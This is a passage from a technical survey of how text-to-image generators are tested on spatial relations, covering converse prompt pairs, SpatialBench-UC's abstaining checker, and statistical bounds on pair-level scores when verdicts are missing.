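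Some of the harmless rewordings are converse rewrites. One item uses "The giraffe is taller than the zebra", its role reversal "The zebra is taller than the giraffe", and its converse "The zebra is shorter than the giraffe". DALL-E 3's SemVarEffect on this item was −0.10. Its picture for the role reversal scored 0.93 with the original sentence and only 0.55 with the reversed one, so DALL-E 3 had probably drawn the giraffe taller again.

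This measure improves on simple agreement, because the always-cat-on-the-left generator would score about 0. But a generator that always reversed the roles could score 1, because the formula uses absolute differences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that consistently wrong pictures can score well. The judge is another weakness, since a judge that overlooks roles will make any generator look insensitive to them. In one item, the judge scored a picture of a teacher's hand on a student's shoulder 0.85 for the sentence with the roles reversed, although a wrong relation should lower the score by up to half.

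### Spatial prompts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VISOR, mostly with older models. Rastegar, Chatalbasheva and colleagues (2025) used it in *InfSplign* to test a method for guiding Stable Diffusion models. They say these models often draw nearly identical pictures for "left of" and "right of". Newer generators are much better at short prompts.

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests position with prompts such as "a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza". *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) compiles results in which position accuracy is 7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 20% for FLUX.1-dev, 75% for GPT-Image-1 and 76% for Qwen-Image. An improved version of Qwen-Image reaches 93%. The original automatic scorer may now be the main limitation. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving generated pictures, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 36 position pictures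 that the scorer had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 marked 32 of them correct.

Han and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?*, had a person check the labels on Qwen-Image's pictures for 192 two-object prompts. In 187 of the 192 (97%), the right objects were in the right direction. If an equivalent wording of each prompt worked equally well, at most 5.2% of the pairs of pictures would contain an error, so at least 94.8% would have matching layouts.

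The result depends on the definition of a correct layout. Only 152 of the 192 pictures also had a gap between the objects of at least 5% of the picture's width or height. In a separate experiment with a fine-tuned version of Qwen-Image, adding a sentence that asked for such a gap raised the number of successes from 126 to 233 out of 288. The two pictures in each pair started from the same noise, and only three pairs went from success to failure when the sentence was added. This is good evidence that the wording caused the improvement, and the same design would suit tests of equivalent prompts.

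#### Longer prompts

Generators do worse when a prompt contains many requirements. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 generators on 1,230 prompts of about 60 words, each covering ten aspects of a scene. A vision-language model then answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures. On questions about position, Seedream 4.0 scored 57.2%, Qwen-Image 55.6%, Nano Banana 55.5% and GPT-Image-1 53.3%. Random guessing would score about 20%.

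These scores are probably too low, because the judge had to choose the right answer at least four times out of five. Vision-language models can also be poor judges of layout. In Gu and colleagues' test of frames of reference, a vision-language model working alone matched people's verdicts only 65.0% of the time, much less often than their full system did.

GPT-Image-2, a newer model, seems able to handle at least some complicated layouts. *GenOlympiad* (2026) includes a prompt with eight relations among ten objects, such as a red cup to the left of a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. It marks GPT-Image-2 as correct and Seedream as failing. However, the prompt also specifies exactly eight objects, so no picture could meet all its requirements, and a single prompt is weak evidence of how reliable either model is.

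### Do newer tests use equivalent prompts?

GenEval, *Everything in Its Place* and *GenOlympiad* score each prompt separately. Han and Zhang compared paired prompts, but the second prompt in each pair asked for something extra. Other researchers have tested equivalent prompts, but most of their rewordings are not converse rewrites. For instance, Gu and colleagues changed the frame of reference.

Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLogic*, reordered statements, so that "a cat on the right and a dog on the left" became "a dog on the left and a cat on the right". They also used more contorted rewordings, such as double negatives. Across all types of rewording, the pictures from the two prompts failed to match in 59% of pairs for FLUX.1-dev and 71% for DALL-E 3. But a pair also failed if the pictures had different numbers of objects, which can happen even when both come from the same prompt,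 so the rewording can't be responsible for all of these mismatches.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, gave nine generators prompts that named two things but not their positions, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". Most of the generators put the first-mentioned thing on the left in over 90% of usable pictures. This tendency probably comes from training data. In two large collections of captioned web images, the first-mentioned object was on the left in 87% to 89% of suitable examples.

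The researchers then used 400 cases in which convention fixes the layout. On a clock face, for example, the 9 is always to the left of the 3, whichever the prompt mentions first. The table shows the percentage of cases in which some generators drew the correct layout.

| | Left object named first | Right object named first | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 81.8 | 28.2 | 46.4 |
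| GPT-Image | 79.5 | 15.3 | 35.8 |
| Midjourney v7 | 90.2 | 21.7 | 31.5 |
| Nano Banana | 93.2 | 17.6 | 24.4 |

The last column is the upper limit on the share of pairs with matching layouts. It is 100 minus the difference between the two scores, because the share of pairs with one right picture and one wrong one must be at least as large as that difference. This assumes that the same cases were usable in both orders. The highest limit among the nine generators, Qwen-Image's, is below 50%, so none of them can have drawn matching layouts for half of the cases.

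Fine-tuning reduced the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-Image on pictures and their mirror images with the same captions, so word order did not predict layout. The model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 57.7% when the prompt named the object on the right first, and did not fall when it named the object on the left first.

A converse rewrite also reverses the order of the objects. The tendency to draw the first-named object on the left therefore helps with "a cup to the left of a plate" but hurts with "a plate to the right of a cup". However, these prompts state the relation, which seems to make a large difference. Han and Zhang's test divided its prompts evenly among four directions, so even if all five of Qwen-Image's failures had been on the 48 "right of" prompts, it would have got 43 of them right.

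Word order may still matter in long prompts, where generators make more mistakes about position. A test would need to rewrite the relations in such prompts as their converses ("A is left of B" as "B is right of A") and generate several images from each version. None of these 2026 tests does that, so VISOR's consistency scores have no current counterpart.

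## How are pair outcomes reported when some images cannot be judged?

VISOR marks a picture wrong if its detector can't find both objects, whether the generator left one out or the detector missed it. *SpatialBench-UC*, which Amine Rostane published in January 2026, lets the automatic judge abstain instead. It also gives every prompt a converse rewrite, so it has to report pairs in which one or both prompts have no verdict. The generators it tests date from 2022 and 2023, and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but any newer test whose judge can abstain has the same reporting problem.

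### The prompts and the generators

Rostane took 50 pairs of objects, drawn from 33 common types, and made four short prompts for each. For a cat and a chair, they would be:

- "A photo of a cat to the left of a chair" and "A photo of a chair to the right of a cat"
- "A photo of a cat above a chair" and "A photo of a chair below a cat"

Each line is an equivalence pair, so the 200 prompts form 100 pairs. The paper calls them "counterfactual pairs", although both prompts in a pair mean the same thing.

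No prompt places the chair on the left, so a generator that always uses the same layout could pass both left/right prompts. The benchmark has no contrast pairs to detect this.

Rostane compared three ways of generating pictures. The first is Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt alone. The second adds BoxDiff, which steers the model's attention so that each object appears inside a chosen box. The third is GLIGEN, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that takes boxes as an extra input. Each method generated four pictures per prompt from different seeds, for a total of 800 per method.

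BoxDiff and GLIGEN have an advantage because the boxes already show where the objects should go. Whoever or whatever placed the boxes had to work out what "left of" and "right of" meant. A high score therefore mostly shows that the generator can follow boxes, and is weak evidence that it understands the converse relation.

### How the checker reaches a verdict

The checker gives each picture a verdict of pass, fail or undecidable. It has five reasons for abstaining, shown here in quotation marks:

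1. A detector called Faster R-CNN looks for the two objects and draws a box around each one it finds. It knows a fixed list of everyday objects and discards detections with a score below 0.5.
2. The checker ignores boxes that cover less than 0.5% of the picture. If either object has no box left, it abstains ("missing").
3. If there are several boxes for the same kind of object and their scores are within 0.1 of each other, the checker can't tell which object the prompt refers to, so it abstains ("ambiguous"). Otherwise, it takes the box with the highest score.
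4. For left/right prompts, the checker abstains if the two boxes share more than half of the total area they cover ("high overlap").
5. The checker compares the centers of the boxes and abstains if they are too close in the direction being tested ("near boundary"). Otherwise, the picture passes or fails.
6. The checker repeats the test on slightly brighter, darker, blurred and resized copies, and abstains if the verdict changes too often ("unstable").

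The last rule never came into play in Rostane's tests.

#### The margin rule

In step 5, the checker divides the distance between the centers by the size of the picture. For left and right, it calculates

d = [x(A) − x(B)] / W,

where A is the object that the prompt names first, B is the other object and W is the width of the picture. The margin is 0.1. A "left of" prompt passes if d is below −0.1 and fails if d is above 0.1, and a "right of" prompt does the opposite. Anything from −0.1 to 0.1 is undecidable. For above and below, the checker uses vertical positions and the picture's height.

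The pictures are 512 pixels wide, so the centers must be more than 51.2 pixels apart. Here are two possible pictures for "a cat to the left of a chair":

| | Cat's center | Chair's center | d | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 150 | 330 | (150 − 330) / 512 = −0.35 | Pass |
| Second picture | 230 | 270 | (230 − 270) / 512 = −0.08 | Undecidable |

VISOR would pass both, because the cat's center is farther left in each. In a real example from the paper, the centers of the chair and the dog in a picture for "chair left of dog" were only 0.054 of the picture's width apart, about 28 pixels, and the checker abstained.

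The rule gives a picture the same verdict under either of two converse prompts. If the first picture had come from "a chair to the right of a cat", A would be the chair, d would be +0.35 and the picture would still pass. So when two equivalent prompts get different verdicts, the difference must come from the pictures or from what the detector finds in them.

#### The confidence score

The checker also gives each verdict a confidence score, which combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

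Conf = (det + ε)^0.4 × (geom + ε)^0.3 × (stab + ε)^0.2 × (agree + ε)^0.1

- *det* is the square root of the product of the two detection scores.
- *geom* is (|d| − 0.1) / 0.15, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is 0 at the margin and reaches 1 when |d| is 0.25.
- *stab* measures how well the verdict holds up on the altered copies.
- *agree* measures whether a second detector, Grounding DINO, supports the verdict. If the second detector fails, *agree* is 0.5.

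The small constant ε avoids exact zeros. Because the formula multiplies its parts, one very low part makes the whole score low. Suppose the detection scores for the first picture in the example are 0.9 and 0.8, the verdict is stable, and the second detector agrees. The confidence is then about 0.94. If the objects were just outside the margin, with |d| at 0.11, the confidence would be about 0.42.

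The second detector can't change a verdict or find an object that the first one missed. Rostane also cautions that the score is not a probability, so a confidence of 0.94 doesn't mean the verdict has a 94% chance of being right.

### Results for single pictures

*SpatialBench-UC* reports three percentages for each method. The pass rate is the share of all pictures that pass. Coverage is the share of all pictures that get a verdict, whether pass or fail. The conditional pass rate is the share of pictures with a verdict that pass.

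| | Pass rate (%) | Coverage (%) | Conditional pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt only | 11.8 | 23.8 | 49.5 |
| With BoxDiff | 40.4 | 42.5 | 95.0 |
| GLIGEN | 51.6 | 52.0 | 99.3 |

With the prompt alone, Stable Diffusion got 94 passes and 96 failures, and the checker could not judge the other 610 pictures. In the pictures it could judge, the objects were on the correct side about half the time, as expected by chance. GLIGEN had only three failures in 800 pictures, but the checker gave no verdict on nearly half of the 800.

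The pass rate alone doesn't separate these problems. A method could score 12% because it puts most objects on the wrong side, or because the checker can't find the objects. The conditional pass rate, however, compares the methods on different sets of pictures. The pictures with verdicts may not be typical, because some objects may be easier both to detect and to place correctly.

#### Why the checker abstained

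The table shows how often the checker abstained for each reason, as a percentage of all pictures.

| | Missing | Ambiguous | High overlap | Near boundary | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 56.00 | 9.12 | 0.25 | 10.88 | 0 | 76.25 |
| With BoxDiff | 45.75 | 7.88 | 0.75 | 3.12 | 0 | 57.50 |
| GLIGEN | 38.25 | 9.62 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 48.00 |

Missing detections account for 73% to 80% of the abstentions. Some of these images are real failures, because the generator left out an object that the prompt asked for. In others, the object may be present but too small or oddly drawn for the detector to recognize. Neither VISOR nor Rostane's checker can distinguish the two cases, so VISOR counts both as generator failures and Rostane's checker abstains on both. Rostane acknowledges that the benchmark partly measures how easy the objects are to detect.

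Real photographs are known to contain the objects, so they can be used to study how much of the problem comes from the detector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied a similar check, also based on box centers, to the What'sUp photographs, using a different detector, OWLv2, and several minimum detection scores. At the lowest threshold, the detector found both objects in every photograph. At the highest, coverage fell to 78.6% solely because of the stricter threshold, with no gain in accuracy, which stayed at about 99%.

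On the more cluttered photographs in VSR, the same change reduced coverage from 99.2% to 46.7% and raised accuracy only from 77.5% to 79.7%. So a test can lose half its verdicts without the rest becoming much more reliable. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also checked 30 VSR items on which the detector gave no answer even with a low threshold. Their method, which reads image patches, scored 73.3% on these, close to its 76.4% on the others. This is some evidence that the layouts in the unanswered items were not unusually hard to read, but 30 items are too few to be sure.

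The choice of detector will also matter for newer generators. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, describe benchmark drift, in which a test keeps the same automatic judge while the generators change, until the judge can no longer assess their images reliably. *EPIC* attributes some of the wrong verdicts in the original GenEval to this problem, because GenEval's fixed detector can fail to recognize objects in pictures from current generators. If a judge can abstain, missed objects lower its coverage instead of adding false failures. But abstaining doesn't help if the detector gives high confidence to a box around the wrong object.

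#### Is a near tie undecidable or wrong?

The near-boundary rule makes sense when a small error in a bounding box could reverse the verdict, but it also applies to pictures whose layout is clear. If a cat sits directly above a chair, their centers have almost the same horizontal position, so the checker abstains on "a cat to the left of a chair", even though a person would probably call the picture wrong.

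For Stable Diffusion with the prompt alone, 87 pictures were near the boundary. If all of them counted as failures, its conditional pass rate would fall from 49.5% to 33.9% (94 of 277). GLIGEN had only one such picture, so its rate would barely change. Some of the 87 may really be borderline, but treating all of them as undecidable makes the weakest method look better.

### The human audit

To set the checker's thresholds, Rostane had one person label 200 of the 2,400 pictures as pass, fail or undecidable. The sample included pictures from every method, relation and type of verdict, and from different levels of confidence where possible. This gives the audit some examples of rare outcomes, such as GLIGEN's failures, but makes the sample unrepresentative, so the checker's accuracy on it may differ from its accuracy on all the pictures.

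Rostane then tried four margins (0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10), three minimum detection scores (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) and three minimum confidence scores (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). The best combination was the one with the lowest value of

J = 10 × false passes + 2 × risk + 0.5 × (1 − coverage).

Here, *false passes* is the share of the checker's confident passes that the person labeled as failures. *Risk* is the share of the checker's confident verdicts that disagree with the person's label, leaving out pictures the person couldn't judge. *Coverage* is the share of the audited pictures on which the checker gave a confident verdict.

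The weights favor caution by penalizing a one-percentage-point increase in false passes as much as a 20-point drop in coverage. The search selected a margin of 0.10 and a minimum confidence of 0.7, the strictest values available, so a stricter setting might have scored better. The minimum detection score made no difference because Faster R-CNN had already discarded all detections below 0.5.

The selected margin was larger than the original one. Under the new settings, the pass rate for Stable Diffusion without GLIGEN fell from 14.5% to 11.8%, and its coverage fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. GLIGEN's pass rate changed only from 51.8% to 51.6%, because it usually placed the objects far apart. Changing the margin can therefore change the scores for the same pictures, and the size of the change depends on the generator.

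The minimum confidence of 0.7 doesn't affect the main results. The five reasons for abstaining account for every undecidable picture, so no picture was ruled undecidable because of a low confidence score. Rostane used the threshold to study how errors and coverage change when the checker keeps only its most confident verdicts.

The audit checked the geometry rule and exposed errors, such as a BoxDiff picture that the rule wrongly passed for "chair above dog". But it had only one annotator, so it can't show how often people would disagree about the same picture. Rostane also used the same 200 labels to choose the thresholds and to measure the resulting errors, which tends to make a checker look more accurate than it would be on new pictures. The paper recommends a larger audit with several annotators and separate pictures for the final test.

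### The trouble with comparing centers

A margin helps when two objects are nearly level, but it doesn't solve every problem with comparing their centers. *Why Settle for Mid* (Rezaei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog that is under the branches of a wide tree, with its center to the right of the tree's center. VISOR passes the picture for "a dog to the right of a tree", but people would not describe it that way.

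Rostane's checker can make the same mistake. Suppose the picture is 100 units wide, the tree stretches from 10 to 90 and the dog from 55 to 75. The centers are at 50 and 65, so d is 0.15, and the picture passes. The overlap rule is unlikely to help because the dog's box is much smaller than the tree's. Even if the dog's box is entirely inside the tree's, the area they share is only a small part of the area they cover together.

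Rezaei and colleagues propose a score that uses the whole shape of each object. If one point is chosen at random from the dog and one from the tree, the score for "right of" is the probability that the dog's point is farther right, minus the probability that it is farther left. Negative results are set to 0, and the score is 1 when the whole dog is to the right of the whole tree.

In the example, if the points are spread evenly across each object's width, the dog's point is farther right 68.75% of the time and farther left 31.25% of the time, giving a score of 0.375. Rezaei and colleagues set the pass threshold at 0.5, so this picture fails. The score also works for converse rewrites, because "the tree is to the left of the dog" involves comparing the same points.

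The score was tested on 2,000 pictures from four generators. Three people judged whether each picture contained both objects in the right relation, without a strict definition of "right". The table compares the two automatic scores with these judgments.

| | VISOR | Whole-shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's judgments | 0.551 | 0.755 |
| Verdicts that matched people's (%) | 76.5 | 88.9 |
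| Passes that people agreed with (%) | 62.3 | 88.8 |

(The paper labels the figures in the last row "recall", but its numbers fit together only if the labels for precision and recall are swapped.)

People rejected more than a third of the pictures that VISOR passed. The gap was larger on pictures in which one object partly hid another, where the correlation was 0.241 for VISOR and 0.582 for the whole-shape score, which wasn't reduced to a pass or a fail for this comparison. The two methods also use different detectors, so some of the improvement may come from the detectors rather than from replacing centers with shapes. VISOR also has no margin and never abstains, so the study doesn't show how often people would reject a pass from Rostane's checker.

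The whole-shape score also handles near ties differently. When one object is directly above the other, the probabilities of being farther right and farther left nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0 and the picture fails both "left of" and "right of". This is probably closer to human judgment than abstaining.

### What happens to a pair?

If each prompt has one verdict, a pair has six possible outcomes. The table shows what each outcome would mean for a pair of equivalent prompts, and which of the three columns in Rostane's pair table it would fit best.

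| Verdicts | Layouts | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and pass | Match, both right | Both-pass |
| Fail and fail | Match, both wrong | None |
| Pass and fail | Differ | One-sided |
| Pass and undecidable | Unknown | Undecidable |
| Fail and undecidable | Unknown | Undecidable |
| Undecidable and undecidable | Unknown | Undecidable |

The results for the 100 pairs were as follows. The "undecidable" column is what the paper calls undecidable mass.

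| | Both-pass (%) | Undecidable (%) | One-sided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19 | 81 | 0 |
| With BoxDiff | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| GLIGEN | 74 | 26 | 0 |

Rostane concludes that contradictions are rare compared with undecidable pairs. Taken literally, the table contains no contradictions at all. It also implies that there are no pairs in which both prompts fail, since each row already adds up to 100%.

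This is surprising for Stable Diffusion with the prompt alone, because about half of its judged pictures failed. If those 96 failures counted toward the pairs in the usual way, at least a few pairs should have had one pass and one failure, or two failures. The result is probably due to how the benchmark combines the verdicts on four pictures into one verdict for a prompt.

#### Reconstructing the pair table

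*SpatialBench-UC* doesn't state how it combines seeds in the pair table. It names the code files that produced the results but gives no download link. The explanation below is therefore an inference from the published totals.

The paper reports how many prompts pass under two other definitions. A prompt passes "best-of-4" if at least one of its four pictures passes, and "all-of-4" if all of them do. For Stable Diffusion with the prompt alone, 34% of the 200 prompts (68) pass best-of-4 and 1% (2) pass all-of-4.

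The 19 both-pass pairs contain 38 passing prompts, but only two prompts have four passing pictures, so the pair table can't be using the all-of-4 rule. It can't be using a rule that requires at least two passing pictures out of four either. The 68 prompts share 94 passing pictures, and each prompt has at least one. The two prompts with four passing pictures account for eight, which leaves 86 for the other 66 prompts. At most 20 of those can have two or more, so at most 22 prompts could pass under this rule, fewer than the 38 in the table.

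The natural remaining rule is best-of-4. If that is correct, 68 − 38 = 30 passing prompts are not in both-pass pairs. Each of these must be in a different pair, because two in the same pair would make it both-pass. Since no pair is one-sided, all 30 pairs are in the undecidable column. The same calculation works for the other two methods.

| | Prompts that pass | Of these, in both-pass pairs | Undecidable pairs with one passing prompt | Undecidable pairs with none |
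|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 68 | 38 | 30 | 51 |
| With BoxDiff | 152 | 132 | 20 | 14 |
| GLIGEN | 157 | 148 | 9 | 17 |

So 30 of the 81 undecidable pairs for Stable Diffusion alone, and 20 of the 34 for BoxDiff, would contain one prompt that the checker had passed. The other prompt in such a pair has no passing picture, but it may have failing ones. The generator could have drawn the cat on the left for one wording and on the right in every picture the checker could judge for the other, and the pair would still count as undecidable.

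The benchmark might instead count a pair as both-pass only when the two passing pictures come from the same seed. An undecidable pair could then contain two passing prompts, so the 30 prompts would be spread over 15 to 30 pairs. A substantial share of the undecidable pairs would still contain a pass.

#### Where did the failures go?

Best-of-4 defines when a prompt passes but not when it fails. Suppose a prompt fails if at least one of its pictures fails and none passes. There would then be no one-sided or both-fail pairs only if every failing prompt were paired with a prompt that had no verdict on any of its four pictures. That is possible but would be surprising, since both prompts in a pair name the same two objects.

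A stricter rule, under which a prompt fails only when all four of its pictures fail, would fit the table much better. Almost no prompt would fail, because only 12% of Stable Diffusion's pictures were failures and most prompts had at least one picture without a verdict. A prompt with three failures and one abstention would be undecidable under this rule. The benchmark may instead put both-fail pairs in the undecidable column, but that wouldn't explain why there are no one-sided pairs.

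Under either explanation, the zeros in the one-sided column are poor evidence that the generators handle equivalent prompts the same way. The stricter rule is so unlikely to record a failure that contradictions could be common among the pictures without appearing in the table.

#### Four attempts make a pass easy

Best-of-4 also makes the both-pass rate hard to interpret. A generator that always draws both objects clearly but places them at random, regardless of the relation in the prompt, would put them on the correct side half the time. Its chance of getting at least one of four pictures right would be 1 − (½)⁴ = 15/16. It would get both prompts in a pair right with probability (15/16)² ≈ 88%, which is higher than the rate for any of the three methods in the table.

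The both-pass rate would therefore depend heavily on whether the checker could find the objects in at least a few pictures. Stable Diffusion alone had a conditional pass rate close to this imaginary generator's, but its both-pass rate was only 19%, probably because so few of its pictures got a verdict. GLIGEN's 74% reflects both accurate placement and higher coverage. Rostane describes the best-of-4 score for single prompts as an optimistic upper bound, and the same warning should apply to pairs.

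The two prompts in a pair also seem to pass together more often than they would by chance. If they passed independently, Stable Diffusion's 34% pass rate would give about 12 both-pass pairs out of 100 instead of 19. This may have little to do with understanding the converse, since both prompts name the same two objects. If the detector finds cats and chairs easily, the images for both prompts are more likely to be judged.

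Comparing pictures from the same seed would avoid most of these problems. There are 100 pairs of prompts and four seeds, so each method has 400 pairs of pictures. For Stable Diffusion alone, the checker would be able to judge both pictures in about 23 pairs if its ability to judge one were independent of its ability to judge the other. The number is probably higher because both pictures are meant to show the same objects. Objects are on the correct side only half of the time, so about half of those pairs should contain one pass and one failure.

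A table of all six outcomes for these 400 pairs would show how often the layouts matched, how often they differed and how often there was no way to tell. Rostane lists the verdict on each picture among the released materials, so anyone with the files could make this table without generating or judging new pictures.

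## What can be inferred from pair-level scores?

A both-pass rate is easier to interpret next to the item accuracy from the same test, because each limits the possible values of the other. Together they also show how many pairs a model got half right and how many it got completely wrong. Undecided pairs and small samples both add uncertainty, but testing more pairs reduces only the uncertainty from small samples.

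### From item accuracy to pairs

Suppose a model answers 90% of the items in 100 pairs correctly, so it makes 20 errors. If every error falls in a different pair, 20 pairs fail and the both-pass rate is 80%. If the errors come two to a pair, only 10 pairs fail and the rate is 90%. In general, if a is the item accuracy and p is the both-pass rate,

max(0, 2a − 1) ≤ p ≤ a.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) credits George Boole with suggesting limits of this kind in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet with formalizing them in 1951. If both items are equally hard and errors on them are independent, p equals a², or 81% in this example.

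Song and colleagues reported that LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 88.85% of questions about the What'sUp photographs correctly and passed 81.03% of role reversals, meaning it got both questions in the pair right. Given its item accuracy, the both-pass rate had to be between 77.7% and 88.85%, and independent errors would give 78.9%. Item accuracy (a) and the both-pass rate (p) also determine how the remaining pairs failed. The share with one right answer is 2(a − p), and the share with none is 1 − 2a + p. The table applies these formulas to two models with the same item accuracy.

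| | Both right (%) | One right (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 81.03 | 15.64 | 3.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.53 | 10.64 | 5.83 |
| Independent errors | 78.94 | 19.81 | 1.24 |

Each question offered two options, so a model that got one of the two questions right gave the same answer to both. A model that got both wrong changed its answer, as it should have, but swapped the two correct answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B passed more pairs than LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and also got more pairs completely wrong, which is unavoidable when item accuracy is equal because the total number of errors is the same. LLaVA-1.5-13B's higher both-pass rate means that its answers changed more often when the roles did, but not that it was right more often.

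The limits apply only if both scores come from the same items. LLaVA-1.5-13B passed 77.39% of location swaps, below the supposed minimum of 77.7%. This is possible because the item accuracy covers only the original questions, while the location-swap score also depends on answers about the swapped pictures.

A both-pass rate slightly above a², where a is item accuracy, is weak evidence that a model treats the two items as related, because differences in difficulty between pairs can also raise the rate. Suppose a model answers every item correctly in half of the pairs and 77.7% of items correctly in the other half. Its item accuracy is 88.85%, so a² is 78.9%, but it passes 80.2% of pairs even if its errors are independent within each half. A rate clearly below a² is more informative, since in contrast pairs it suggests a preference for one answer.

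### What contradictions reveal without an answer key

If a model answers yes to one question in a yes/no equivalence pair and no to the other, exactly one answer is wrong. With a contradiction rate of c, at least c/2 of all answers are therefore wrong. The remaining pairs could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so item accuracy is between c/2 and 1 − c/2. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs has an accuracy between 10% and 90% and a both-pass rate of at most 80%.

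A model that never contradicts itself can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same calculation works for contrast pairs if c is the share of pairs where the answer should change but doesn't.

### Pairs without a verdict

When a judge abstains, the pair's outcome is missing. Let p be the share of all pairs judged correct on both members, u the share without a verdict, and q the unknown share of those undecided pairs in which both members are correct. If the judge's verdicts are correct, the true both-pass rate is p + uq, which lies between p and p + u because q can be anything from 0 to 1.

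Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range rather than a single value. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls limits like these worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the missing outcomes. The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes. A larger test doesn't narrow the gap, since it adds undecided pairs along with decided ones.

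For the three methods in *SpatialBench-UC*, the ranges are:

- Stable Diffusion with the prompt alone: 19% to 100%
- Stable Diffusion with BoxDiff: 66% to 100%
- GLIGEN: 74% to 100%

The upper limits are all 100% because the published table contains no failed pairs. The ranges overlap, so ranking the methods from this table requires a further assumption about the undecided pairs.

#### Which assumption is reasonable?

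Manski describes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Anyone who reads a conditional pass rate as a score for all the pictures makes the strong assumption that outcomes are missing at random, so that undecided cases succeed as often as decided ones. Under this assumption, all three methods in the pair table would score 100%.

Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. There is reason to doubt it here because, if a generator leaves out the cat, that mistake causes both the failure and the missing verdict.

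The opposite assumption, that every undecided pair failed, gives 19%, 66% and 74%. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used a similar rule for single pictures, marking a picture incorrect if the detector couldn't find an object that the prompt asked for. Its checker agreed with people on 83% of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. But *GenEval* also reports that the detector could fail on simple artistic drawings and on overlapping objects of the same type. The rule is harder to defend for newer generators, since in *EPIC* GPT-5.5 accepted some pictures that GenEval's scorer had rejected, including some for position prompts.

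A weaker assumption is that undecided pictures succeed no more often than decided ones. This is reasonable if pictures are undecided mainly because an object wasn't found, since that object is either absent, which is a failure, or probably small or badly drawn. The success rate then lies between the pass rate and the conditional pass rate, which gives 11.8% to 49.5% for the prompt alone, 40.4% to 95.0% for BoxDiff and 51.6% to 99.3% for GLIGEN.

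Under this assumption, GLIGEN is better than the prompt alone because its whole range is higher, but the gap is only two points and could easily be due to chance. BoxDiff's range overlaps both of the others.

If undecided pairs succeed equally often for all three methods, the pair table puts GLIGEN first and the prompt alone last in the expected ranking, at any success rate below 100%. If the success rates differ, the prompt alone would need to get at least 68% of its undecided pairs right to match GLIGEN, even if GLIGEN got none of its own right.

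That would be very unlikely if most of the missing objects were really absent. It would be quite possible if the detector had missed objects that were there, because even random placement would succeed in about 88% of pairs if the table uses the best-of-4 rule. So the ranking depends on why the objects were missing. The detector failed to find an object in 56% of the prompt-only pictures and 38% of GLIGEN's, although the prompts were the same. This suggests that at least part of the problem is what Stable Diffusion drew.

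A person could settle much of this by labeling a random sample of the undecided pictures. For the 610 undecided prompt-only pictures, a sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points, if the person could decide nearly all of them.

Until someone does this, a report can give results under more than one assumption. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of how faster image generators change details such as color, does so in its comparison with human labels. For color, it reports 87% coverage, 91.2% accuracy on clear cases and a "conservative accuracy" of 79.3%, which is the product of the other two figures and so counts every unclear case as an error.

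### How often should a judge abstain?

These ranges assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. A cautious judge makes fewer errors but leaves more pairs undecided. Research on selective prediction studies this trade-off.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for when a recognition system should reject an input. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining. If the system's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 0.3, more than the 0.2 for abstaining, so it should abstain. It should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The rule requires accurate probabilities, which the confidence score in *SpatialBench-UC* doesn't provide.

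The costs can also be hard to choose. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set a maximum error rate instead. They define selective risk as the share of errors among the cases the system answers. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both this risk and the coverage, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve.

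They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The network was right 93.54% of the time when it had to answer every question. The table shows what happened when it could abstain.

| Maximum error rate (%) | Error rate on new pictures (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 78.56 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 84.66 |
| 5 | 4.86 | 95.96 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv chose each threshold using about 5,000 labeled pictures and measured the error rate on about 5,000 others, whereas *SpatialBench-UC* used the same labels for both purposes.

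*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes maximizing coverage at a fixed risk from minimizing risk at a fixed coverage. Fixing the coverage makes it easier to compare two judges, because neither can look more accurate by abstaining more often.

A judge's coverage and error rate can both be worse for pairs than for single pictures. A pair is fully judged only if both of its pictures are, so the limits that item accuracy sets on pair accuracy also apply to coverage. If the judge gives verdicts on 70% of pictures, between 40% and 70% of pairs are fully judged. If 5% of the verdicts in fully judged pairs are wrong, up to 10% of those pairs contain a wrong verdict.

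A risk-coverage curve describes only the cases the judge decides, so even a judge that makes no mistakes on them leaves the range from p to p + u unchanged.

### Sampling error

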